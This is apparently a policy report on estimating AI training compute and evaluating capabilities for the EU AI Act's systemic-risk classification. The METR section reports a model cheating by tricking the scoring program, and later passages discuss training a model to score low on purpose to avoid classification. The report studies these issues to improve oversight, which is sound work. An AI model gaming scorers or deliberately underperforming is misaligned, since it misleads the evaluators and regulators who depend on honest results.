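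### Counting operations

The architecture-based formula needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The computer then works backwards through the layers, calculating how to change each parameter and how much of the error to pass to the previous layer. Each of those two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds another 4.

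Specialists disagree about which formula should come first. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because utilisation is hard to know. Erben and colleagues prefer chip time for regulation because it works for any training method and doesn't require a developer to reveal its architecture or dataset size. They seem to disagree because only a regulator can demand utilisation logs, while an outsider can at least get the parameter count from the files of an openly released model.

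Suppose the firm in Lyon downloaded a model with 30 billion parameters. The firm used 4×10^23 FLOP, so it stays under the one-third threshold if the original took more than 1.2×10^24. Dividing that by 6 × 30 billion gives 6.7 trillion tokens. The estimator now has to find out whether the original developer trained on more text than that. The estimator might find the answer in a technical paper, but probably can't get it by guessing from similar models, because the language models the Commission applies this formula to were trained on anywhere from 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens.

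For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P must be the number of active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, using the larger number overstates compute by a factor of 15. D counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. An outsider who knew only the size of the dataset would underestimate D by a factor of 164.

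Modifiers often freeze most of the original parameters and train the rest. The computer still passes the error back through each frozen parameter but doesn't calculate how to change it, so a frozen parameter takes about 4 operations per token instead of 6. A firm that applies the full formula to its own fine-tuning may overstate its compute by up to 50%.

The formula also leaves out some of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text. The European Commission treats it as negligible if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Taken literally, this would make it negligible even for a model with a billion parameters reading several billion tokens at once. The Commission probably meant the width of the model's layers, a far smaller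 number, rather than the number of parameters.

For models whose parameters take only one bit each, Erben and colleagues suggest replacing the 6 with about 0.16. They base that figure on the energy the chips save, but saving energy doesn't reduce the number of operations. Under EU rules, the Commission counts all operations equally at any precision, so a developer that used 0.16 would probably under-report its compute.

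### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, for anyone to try both formulas. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and a dense architecture, meaning that it uses all of them for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

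About 5% of the training used very long texts. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation, including the extra attention computation, gives 4.06×10^25 operations, about 6% more. For the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17×10^16 operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, or about 6.5 per parameter per token, which would make 4.1×10^25 over the whole run.

For chip time, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue entry with Meta's training table, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta reported utilisation of around 40% for the main phase of training:

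30.84×10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4.4×10^25 FLOP

This is 16% above the simple operation count and 8% above the detailed one. Restarts or less efficient phases may have taken up some of the hours.

If an outsider knew the chip-hours but knew only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the estimate would range from 2.2×10^25 to 6.6×10^25 FLOP. The whole range is above the EU's 10^25 threshold for the systemic-risk class, and utilisation would have to fall to about 9% to bring the total down to it. With a quarter of the chip-hours, the range would be 5.5×10^24 to 1.6×10^25, and the estimator would need to know the utilisation more precisely to tell whether the total exceeded the threshold.

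The same applies to a company that modifies this model. A third of the range is 7.3×10^24 to 2.2×10^25, so the uncertainty affects only a company whose own training compute falls between those figures, and few modifications use close to that much.

An outsider could still misread the published inputs. Microsoft's page also gives a total of 39.3 million hours, which covers three models of different sizes. Using that total would raise the estimate to 5.6×10^25. Using the correct hours with the H100's 8-bit speed would raise it to 8.8×10^25. Neither mistake would put Llama on the wrong side of the EU threshold, but either could misclassify a smaller model.

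### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, writing a token of an answer takes only the forward pass, about 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes the usual 6. If the model writes G tokens and the developer trains on T of them, the compute is roughly:

C ≈ 2 · P · G + 6 · P · T

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 2 trillion tokens and the developer trains on half of them. Generating the tokens takes 4×10^23 FLOP and training takes 6×10^23, for a total of 10^24. If the developer keeps only one token in twenty, training falls to 6×10^22 FLOP, but generation still takes 4×10^23. An outsider who knew only how many tokens the developer trained on would miss almost nine-tenths of the compute. If scoring counts toward the total, a separate model that scores the answers adds about 2 FLOP per token it reads for each of its parameters.

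Two cases in Erben and colleagues show how widely this component can vary. When the research institute AllenAI trained Tülu 405B to favour answers that another AI model had rated as more useful, the step took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original model's compute. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned by playing itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. Recent reasoning models lie in between. Reinforcement learning accounted for a significant share of DeepSeek's total compute.

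Chip time includes this work without a token count, but the work needs its own utilisation figure. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chips spend longer waiting for memory than in pre-training. Applying the pre-training utilisation to all the hours will therefore probably overstate the total.

### Records held by cloud companies

If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company knows from its billing how many the developer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues draw here on *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues that proposes using cloud companies as intermediaries in regulating AI. A cloud company could tell a regulator whether a job looks like large-scale training and how much computing the customer could have done. Tens of thousands of chips running for weeks on a fast shared network are good evidence of large-scale training.

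The second figure is essentially an upper bound, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work or left them idle. Traffic between the chips allows a closer estimate, but it is still only an upper bound on any one training run.

An upper bound on training compute can be enough to show that a developer stayed below a threshold. An H100 running at full theoretical speed needs about 2.8 million hours to reach 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 million with 8-bit numbers. A developer that rented a million H100 hours therefore can't have reached 10^25 FLOP in either format, whatever its utilisation.

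The argument works only if the developer used no other chips. A developer that wanted to hide a large run could divide it among several cloud companies, and each would truthfully report a reassuringly low figure to the regulator. Some developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so the records aren't independent. Access is also a problem for the EU, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer voluntarily ask its cloud company to confirm the figures. An outside estimator could ask its client for the same confirmation.

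Public announcements are a poor substitute for bills when a developer owns its chips. Meta announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours. The announcement shows that Meta could train a model above the threshold, but not whether any particular model was above it.

### Electricity

An estimator can also convert electricity use into chip-hours and then use the hardware formula. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind its database of AI models, calculates the power a training run draws by multiplying the number of chips by the rated power of each, then by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 to account for cooling and other losses in a 2025 data centre. For H100s rated at 700 watts, this comes to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Dividing the metered energy by that figure gives the chip-hours.

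This formula gives about 42 gigawatt-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. An estimator who divided that by the chip's 700 watts without accounting for server and cooling power would get nearly twice the true number of chip-hours. Actual power draw can also differ from the rated figure.

Meter readings have to cover the whole training run, because a reading taken at the wrong moment could be almost meaningless. Willison quotes a passage in which Meta's engineers describe power use across the data centre jumping by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted together. Epoch AI's formula puts the run's entire draw at about 23 megawatts for the 16,384 chips Meta used. Readings from a meter that also serves other customers' machines are no more useful.

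EU developers already have to include known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use it as a check. This works only if the energy was measured rather than calculated from the chip-hours. Meta's table gives carbon emissions for each of its three models, from which an outsider could try to work out the energy and then the chip-hours. But the emissions come to about 290 tonnes per million chip-hours for every model, so Meta evidently calculated them from the hours at a fixed rate, and they can't be used to confirm the hours independently.

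### Working back from benchmark scores

If nothing is known about the chips or the data, an outsider can still estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects scores for models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then uses the curve to find the amount of compute that corresponds to the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed. This method needs no cooperation from the developer, but it is much weaker than the other methods.

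One difficulty is the shape of the curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a single capability scale by combining 38 benchmarks, then related capability to compute:

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

Here k describes how much capability rises with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the training methods and data. Their average for k is 0.168. On a benchmark with their reference slope, a rise from 50% to 51% then corresponds to about 27% more compute, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to about 66 times as much, so a nearly perfect score gives very little information about how a model was trained.

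Combining benchmarks helps, but small differences in capability still correspond to large differences in compute. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another. At the average k, a difference of 0.2 units corresponds to a factor of 3.3 in compute. The factor is 5 at the lowest k in the study and 2.7 at the highest.

The larger difficulty is that b keeps rising, so each year a model needs less compute to reach the same score. Ho and colleagues put the reduction at about sixfold a year, with a range from no reduction to fiftyfold. They estimated k from only three model families, each with four models. The first two Llama generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. The yearly gain is ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold,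 when measured on the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable ones.

An estimator has to pick a rate of efficiency improvement from this range, and the choice matters more the further apart in time the compared models are. Suppose an undisclosed model matches the scores of one that took 1.2×10^26 FLOP two years earlier. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the new model needed a ninth of that, or 1.3×10^25 FLOP. If it improves sixfold, the new model needed a thirty-sixth, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2 after one year and 4 after two, and here they fall on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI reduced this problem for leading models of 2024 by comparing them only with models of the same age and similar methods, but that requires recent models with disclosed compute.

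Benchmark scores can't be used to estimate training compute for some models. A small distilled model can score well with little compute of its own, so Ho and colleagues removed such models from their data. A developer can also raise a model's scores by training it on similar questions, or lower them on purpose.

Using the result in a legal filing is also close to circular, because the AI Act uses compute as evidence of capability and this method infers compute from capability. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude such estimates when studying how compute affects benchmark scores. A regulator that wants to know whether a model has high-impact capabilities would do better to look at the scores. The one-third rule, however, depends on the original model's compute and not its capability, so a modifier applying it may have no other method.

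### How errors combine

Both main formulas are products, so a 20% error in one input produces a 20% error in the result. If several errors are independent, some will probably cancel, and the combined relative error is about the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if an estimator knows the peak speed exactly, the number of chips and the running time each within 5%, and the utilisation within 20%, the combined error is √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.20²), or about 21%. Knowing the number of chips and the running time exactly would reduce it only to 20%, so improving the utilisation estimate matters most.

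If all the errors run in the same direction, they multiply, and the true figure in the same example could be 32% above the estimate (1.05 × 1.05 × 1.20). Errors are more likely to share a direction when one assumption affects several inputs, or when a developer chooses each value with the same outcome in mind.

Total training compute is the sum of the compute used in each phase. A developer might know that pre-training took 8×10^24 FLOP, within 10%, and that reinforcement learning took 5×10^23 FLOP, but only within a factor of three. The total could then be anywhere from 7.4×10^24 to 1.03×10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning is only about 6% of the central estimate, but its uncertainty is large enough to extend the range past the 10^25 threshold. Leaving it out would be worse than estimating it roughly, because an omission always lowers the total, while errors in estimates can go in either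 direction and partly cancel.

Using both formulas produces two estimates. Erben and colleagues recommend averaging them, but the body of their study uses the geometric mean and the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. The choice hardly matters for Llama. But if one formula gives 7.2×10^24 and the other 1.44×10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02×10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.6×10^24. These fall on opposite sides of 10^25, so estimators sharing a methodology have to agree on one mean before anyone sees the figures. Averaging also helps little if one input is well documented and the other is a guess.

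### Margins of 30%, twofold and tenfold

The European Commission allows a margin of 30% of the reported estimate, based on the developer's "best judgement". The developer must document its assumptions and the uncertainty, but the Commission doesn't specify how often the true figure has to fall within the margin. Because the test is the developer's own judgement, an estimate that turns out to be 50% wrong doesn't by itself show that the developer broke the rule.

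An outsider who knows the exact chip-hours may still be unable to meet the margin, because they have to estimate utilisation. If utilisation is between 30% and 50%, which Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, an estimate that assumes 40% will differ from the true compute by at most 25% of the reported figure. If utilisation is between 20% and 60%, the difference could be as much as 50%. Whether the same evidence meets the margin therefore depends on which range the estimator cites.

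Erben and colleagues write that the two formulas can differ by up to a factor of 2 when some of the inputs are guesses. That figure comes from Epoch AI, which compared both methods on a few models in an appendix and found a gap of at most a factor of 1.7. In a later comparison of 23 models in Erben and colleagues' study, the average difference was a factor of 1.4. These figures measure how far the two estimates are from each other, not how far either is from the true value. They also come from models whose developers published enough for both calculations, and a secretive developer's model may be harder to estimate.

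For suspected under-reporting, Erben and colleagues suggest a much wider margin, treating a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's two figures as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that used 1.8×10^25 FLOP but claimed 9×10^24 would escape the systemic-risk presumption, yet its figures would differ by only a factor of 2, which a reviewer could attribute to the method. A tenfold gap is a sensible threshold for presuming that something is wrong, but if a developer has complete logs, a reviewer should ask questions well before that, since Llama's two figures are only 16% apart.

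### Epoch AI's public estimates

The best-known outside estimates are in Epoch AI's database. If a developer has reported its compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it estimates compute by counting operations, from chip time if it can't count them, or from benchmark scores if it can't use either method. It fills gaps with assumptions, for example that Google used its own chips of the right generation. A language model sorts the entries by number format, and had an error rate of 4% in a test on 192 models.

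Each entry has a confidence grade, which stands for a range that Epoch AI expects to contain the true value 90% of the time. For a model estimated at exactly 10^25 FLOP, the grades would mean:

| Grade | Margin | Range around 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 3.2×10^23 to 3.1×10^26 |

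Even the best grade allows a far wider margin of error than the Commission's 30%. This is partly because Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for its compute, size and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain. Figures that developers report directly also get "confident", the highest grade. An entry's compute figure may therefore be much more accurate than its grade suggests, but a reviewer would need to see the calculation to tell.

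Epoch AI uses its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. OpenAI didn't disclose how it trained the model, so Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports of the chips and the training time. A speculative estimate has to be above 3.1×10^26 for its whole range to be above the EU threshold. Epoch AI's description of its methods gives no compute figures for closed models of 2026. Developers have disclosed little about these models, so estimates of their compute will probably rest on similarly thin evidence.

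The description also contains no comparison between Epoch AI's estimates and figures that developers disclosed later. For the benchmark method, Epoch AI checks that the estimates stay reasonable when it withholds some of the scores. This check shows that the estimates don't depend too much on one test, but not that they are close to the true compute. The 90% attached to the grades is therefore a judgement that doesn't yet have a track record behind it. Estimators could build one by choosing models with disclosed compute, such as Llama 3.1, and having someone who hasn't seen the figure estimate it from the other public facts.

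### When every input comes from the developer

Agreement between methods is reassuring only if their inputs come from different sources. Suppose a developer trained a model with 1.6×10^25 FLOP but reports half its tokens and half its chip-hours. Estimates from the operation count and from chip time would both be 8×10^24 FLOP, half the true figure. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods in this way can't detect fraudulent reporting.

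Even an honest developer's two compute figures may agree only because the developer calculated one from the other. NVIDIA calculates utilisation by dividing the operations the model needs for a batch of text, which come from its architecture, by the operations the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. If a developer calculates utilisation this way over the whole run and puts the result into the hardware formula, the chips and hours cancel out, leaving the original operation count. A reviewer therefore has to ask how the developer obtained its utilisation before treating the two figures as separate evidence.

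Both calculations can also leave out the same work. A developer that forgets to include reinforcement learning, or decides that it doesn't count, will probably leave its tokens out of one calculation and its chip-hours out of the other.

A figure from an outside source is a better check than a third calculation from the developer's own numbers. If the cloud company's bill shows twice the reported chip-hours, the developer has to explain how the other half were used. The bill doesn't prove that the extra hours went into this model, and a matching bill doesn't rule out a second run on another company's chips. Of the calculations here, only the one based on benchmark scores might reveal that run, because the model could score suspiciously well for its declared compute.

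## Estimating capabilities from outside the developer

A developer above the 10^25 FLOP threshold may still argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and may need an outsider to produce the evidence. Article 51 of the EU AI Act does not specify how to evaluate these capabilities beyond requiring "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

### A comparison with the best models of the day

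To decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities, the European Commission compares it with the models that were most advanced at the time of notification. The Act doesn't say how many models count as the most advanced, how far behind the leader a model can be and still qualify, or whether it has to keep up on every capability or only on average.

The Commission could address some of this by adding benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, but it seems in no hurry. According to LexisNexis, the criteria for systemic risk were among the work it set aside for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the compute threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. If the threshold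 stays where it is, more and more developers will exceed it with models far less capable than the best, and they will have good reason to contest their models' classification.

### Contesting the presumption

A developer contests classification in the same notification that reports its compute. It bears the burden of proving that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The European Commission then asks whether the developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. An evaluation that doesn't establish whether the model matches the most capable models will probably fail that test.

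The Commission strongly advises submitting any relevant information about capability besides actual or forecast benchmark results, such as the model's architecture and size, its training data and techniques, the tools it will use and the length of text it can handle. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.2×10^25 FLOP has an easier case to make than one at 4×10^25.

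A developer may argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as the reason, because in its view the risk is still there and the developer still has to manage it. Any dispute is therefore mainly about the model's capabilities.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition for the class. Before rejecting them, the Commission shows the developer a draft decision, and the developer may respond and consult the file. A developer has two weeks to notify, which is very little time to hire an evaluator and test a model, so one that expects to contest should commission the work well before that deadline.

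An acceptance can also lapse, and the developer then has to notify again, if the facts behind it change substantially or the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete, wrong or misleading.

The Commission can also use capability evidence to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the kinds of input and output, and training compute, or estimated training cost, time or energy as a proxy for it. Six months after designation, the developer can request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. A large improvement in the leading models over those six months would presumably count as such a reason.

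### The steps of an evaluation

An outside evaluator makes several choices before scoring a model, and each can raise or lower the score. A shared methodology has to specify these choices in advance.

| Step | What the methodology must fix | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tests | Benchmarks and their versions, before anyone sees a score | The result changes when one test is dropped |
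| Secure access | The exact model version, its filters and any usage limits | Many refusals, or scores that shift after an update |
| Draw out the best performance | Instructions, length of answer, number of attempts | Unfinished answers, or scores below chance |
| Fix tools and surrounding software | The tools, and how the software manages the model's memory of the task | A large jump when the same model runs in other software |
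| Score | What counts as success, and what to do about cheating and faulty questions | Correct answers marked wrong, or passes without the work |
| State uncertainty | Number of runs and how to calculate the range | A second run reverses the conclusion |
| Compare | Reference models, under the same conditions | Reference scores copied from launch announcements |

For the first step, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest criteria for choosing benchmarks in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Like Erben and colleagues, they wrote as outside experts for the JRC. They want benchmarks that researchers generally accept, that measure general abilities and that cover something the other tests miss. As a rough guide, a benchmark shouldn't cost more than $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days. They would drop a benchmark as saturated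 once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. They prefer public tests so that developers can run them themselves, but because public questions can end up in training data, they also suggest that the authority keep some hidden ones.

Access affects what the evaluator is testing. An outsider who sends questions over the internet tests the model together with the developer's filters, and the score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer. An evaluator with a copy of the weights can test the model alone. According to Stan, the Commission's new powers let it evaluate a model before release, so it can check the result itself. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

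Elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, is the easiest step to get wrong without noticing. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' own trial of four benchmarks on 33 models, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model then among the strongest available, came 31st. It kept reaching the length limit before submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, came fifth.

A reviewer could have spotted the problem without knowing anything about DeepSeek. R1 scored 7.1% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives about 25%. A model that does much worse than guessing usually isn't answering the questions. The same table gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73.3% on hard mathematics problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results statistically, which might explain the Llama 2 score. They acknowledge the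 trial's failures and present it only as a proof of concept, but an estimate submitted to a regulator could easily contain the same mistakes.

### From many benchmarks to one score

A regulator that has to decide whether one model matches another can't do much with a page of unrelated percentages. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built with the method in Ho and colleagues' study, turns them into one number. It treats each benchmark as having a difficulty and each model as having a capability, both on the same scale:

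P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

P is the model's expected score, C is its capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI fits all the values of C, D and a together to the scores it has collected.

Take two benchmarks with difficulties 0 and 2, both with a slope of 1. A model with capability 1 should score 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Now a new model arrives and scores 82% and 38%. Turning the formula around gives

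C = D + (1/a) · ln(P / (1 − P))

which is 0 + 1.52 for the first benchmark and 2 − 0.49 for the second. Both put the model's capability at about 1.5.

Because the first two benchmarks agree, we can use them to predict the model's score on a third. If the third has difficulty 4, the model should score about 8%. A score of 1% on that test alone would put its capability at −0.6. A gap this large suggests a weakness in one area or, quite possibly, a broken test setup.

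Models can be compared even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose a developer reports 82% on the easy benchmark and a rival reports 50% on the hard one. The formula gives the developer's model 1.5 and the rival's 2.0, even though the developer reported the higher score. This matters because developers publish results on different benchmarks, and an outsider often has to work with whatever results are available.

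The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. By September 2026 it had scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. A model with GPT-5's score would have been among the leaders in August 2025 but 17 points behind the leading model thirteen months later. Scores can shift slightly when Epoch AI refits the index. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, so a filing has to state which edition it used.

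A single score works well if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, which is mostly but not entirely true. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial, one dimension accounted for 69% of the differences between models on the four benchmarks, and a second accounted for another 18%. A model that matches the leaders at programming but is mediocre elsewhere would get a middling score, even though its programming ability may be what worries the regulator.

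A capability profile keeps that information. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring models separately in cognitive domains, such as conceptualisation and abstraction, or quantitative and logical reasoning, using tasks annotated for how much of each ability they demand. It then combines the domain scores into a measure of generality to determine whether a model is general-purpose. It would be sensible for a developer contesting a classification to submit both the profile and the combined score, because the combined score alone could let the developer hide a strong area behind a weak one.

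### The proposal from the JRC's experts

Hobbhahn and colleagues have the most concrete method for the legal test itself. They also combine benchmarks into one score, but use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. To calculate a model's score, an evaluator writes its result on each of their four benchmarks as a fraction, multiplies each fraction by the benchmark's weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25. The table gives the weights and the results of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

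| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge, by multiple choice | 2.60 | 73.5% |
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard questions for experts | 3.27 | 43.9% |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest part of a set of mathematics problems | 2.30 | 47.6% |
| HumanEval | Short pieces of programming | 1.98 | 90.2% |

Each model then either reaches the score of a chosen reference model or doesn't. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reference, and its score works out as:

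1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98

Without rounding the weights, the score is 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reach that score, including GPT-4o itself. With o1-preview as the reference, only two would. The choice of reference model, rather than the formula, therefore determines which models are in the class, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the authority as a legal and policy decision. They note that by July 2025 a stronger reference, such as o1 or Claude Sonnet 4, would have been more realistic.

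Two models in the table show that a model trained with more compute can score lower on capability. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train and scores 0.52, below GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83, well above GPT-4o. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Under this illustrative standard, Meta would have had an argument for removing Llama from the class, and the Commission would have had one for designating DeepSeek-V3. Meta's argument would have been weaker than Llama's score suggests, though, because the Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and Llama's was almost four times the threshold.

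To save money, the proposal tests models in tiers. A model that scores under 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The second tier sets limits of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only models that pass both tiers take the expensive tests, which use longer programming and machine-learning tasks. The percentages are only examples, but the rule would need to specify whether a model fails the second tier by falling below one limit or only by falling below both. Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5, would fail under the first reading and pass under the second. DeepSeek-R1, with its broken setup, would have failed the first tier, and nobody would have had a reason to check the result.

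Scores near the threshold are uncertain. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94, just short of GPT-4o. It would have passed GPT-4o with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, which is three or four of the test's 198 questions. With so few questions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the data can't reliably separate the two models. The proposal averages three runs of this test, which reduces the random variation in the model's answers but not the error that comes from which questions are on the test.

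The choice of benchmarks matters as much. Without MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large would have passed the threshold, because its combined score on the other three tests was higher than GPT-4o's with either the proposal's weights or a plain average.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method's robustness by removing benchmarks, removing models and adding random noise to the scores, and concluded that it was robust enough for practical purposes. Removing one benchmark reversed the order of only 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. This is good evidence that the method separates strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence about a model next to the threshold, because a few reversed pairs are enough to change that model's classification. The developer of such a model shouldn't be able to call the presumption manifestly wrong based on three questions.

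They recommend revising the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months. HumanEval, one of the four tests in their trial, may already have been saturated by May 2025. Under a shared methodology, every result would need a date and probably an expiry date too.

### How far the method can move a result

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard software and 99.9% in a version that used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

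The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, since every model gets the same software. But 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do for a customer who has OpenAI's features. For the EU test, a developer that ran its own model in plain software and compared the result with the 99.9% would look much further behind than it is. A fair comparison gives both models the same software or gives each the best available for it, and an evaluator with enough time should do both.

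Scoring rules can change a result even more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a logistic curve of success against task length. If a model tricks the scoring program instead of doing the task, an evaluator can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

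Sol's highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times its lowest, 11.3 hours, and the difference could decide a legal comparison. METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so Sol would be behind it at the lowest figure and could be far ahead at the highest. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so only the lowest of Sol's three figures is within the test's range. It doesn't regard the June figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a claim about whether a model can do honest work, but an evaluator making a claim about risk should report the cheating separately, because finding a flaw in a scoring program is also a capability.

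Benchmark questions can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposed basket, asks a model to fix 500 real software problems and runs automatic tests on its code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

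OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores, while remembered answers raise them. The two defects may also combine, because a model that remembers the official solution could pass a faulty test that an original, correct solution fails. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI now rates it as flawed. The benchmark had these defects despite years of heavy use, so a methodology should require someone to read a sample of both failed and passed answers before anyone signs the result.

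### What a failed test can and cannot show

It is easier to prove that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A legitimate solution shows that the model can solve the problem, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different instructions or tools, or with more attempts. A developer contesting classification has to prove that a capability is absent.

A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 straight failures, the upper limit is about 3%. Even 3% may be enough for a user who can check the answers easily, since 100 attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 95% of the time.

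More attempts don't help if every attempt has the same fault, as DeepSeek-R1's did. The best protection is to run a reference model, known to have the capability, in the same setup. If the reference model also fails, the setup is at fault. This check can still mislead, because a setup can work well for one model and badly for another. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that the evaluator needs only relative differences between models, not each model's best performance. That holds only if a mediocre setup lowers every model's performance by about the same amount, and their table shows that it may not.

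Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market and in use. A pre-release test that didn't find a capability should therefore count for less once customers have found better ways to use the model.

A developer contesting its model's classification wants low scores, although developers usually want high ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues say it could get them deliberately by training the model to do badly or by testing it half-heartedly. They expect concern for reputation to discourage both, since customers don't want a weak model. But the notification is confidential, so a developer could give the Commission a low score and advertise a high one. A reviewer should therefore compare the filing with the launch announcement and ask about any difference.

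They would also forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower scores, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch it. If the authority gets substantially better results with the methods the developer says it used, the authority's result should prevail. This is the right rule because one sound success outweighs any number of failures. It would be stronger if it also covered better methods that the developer could reasonably have tried.

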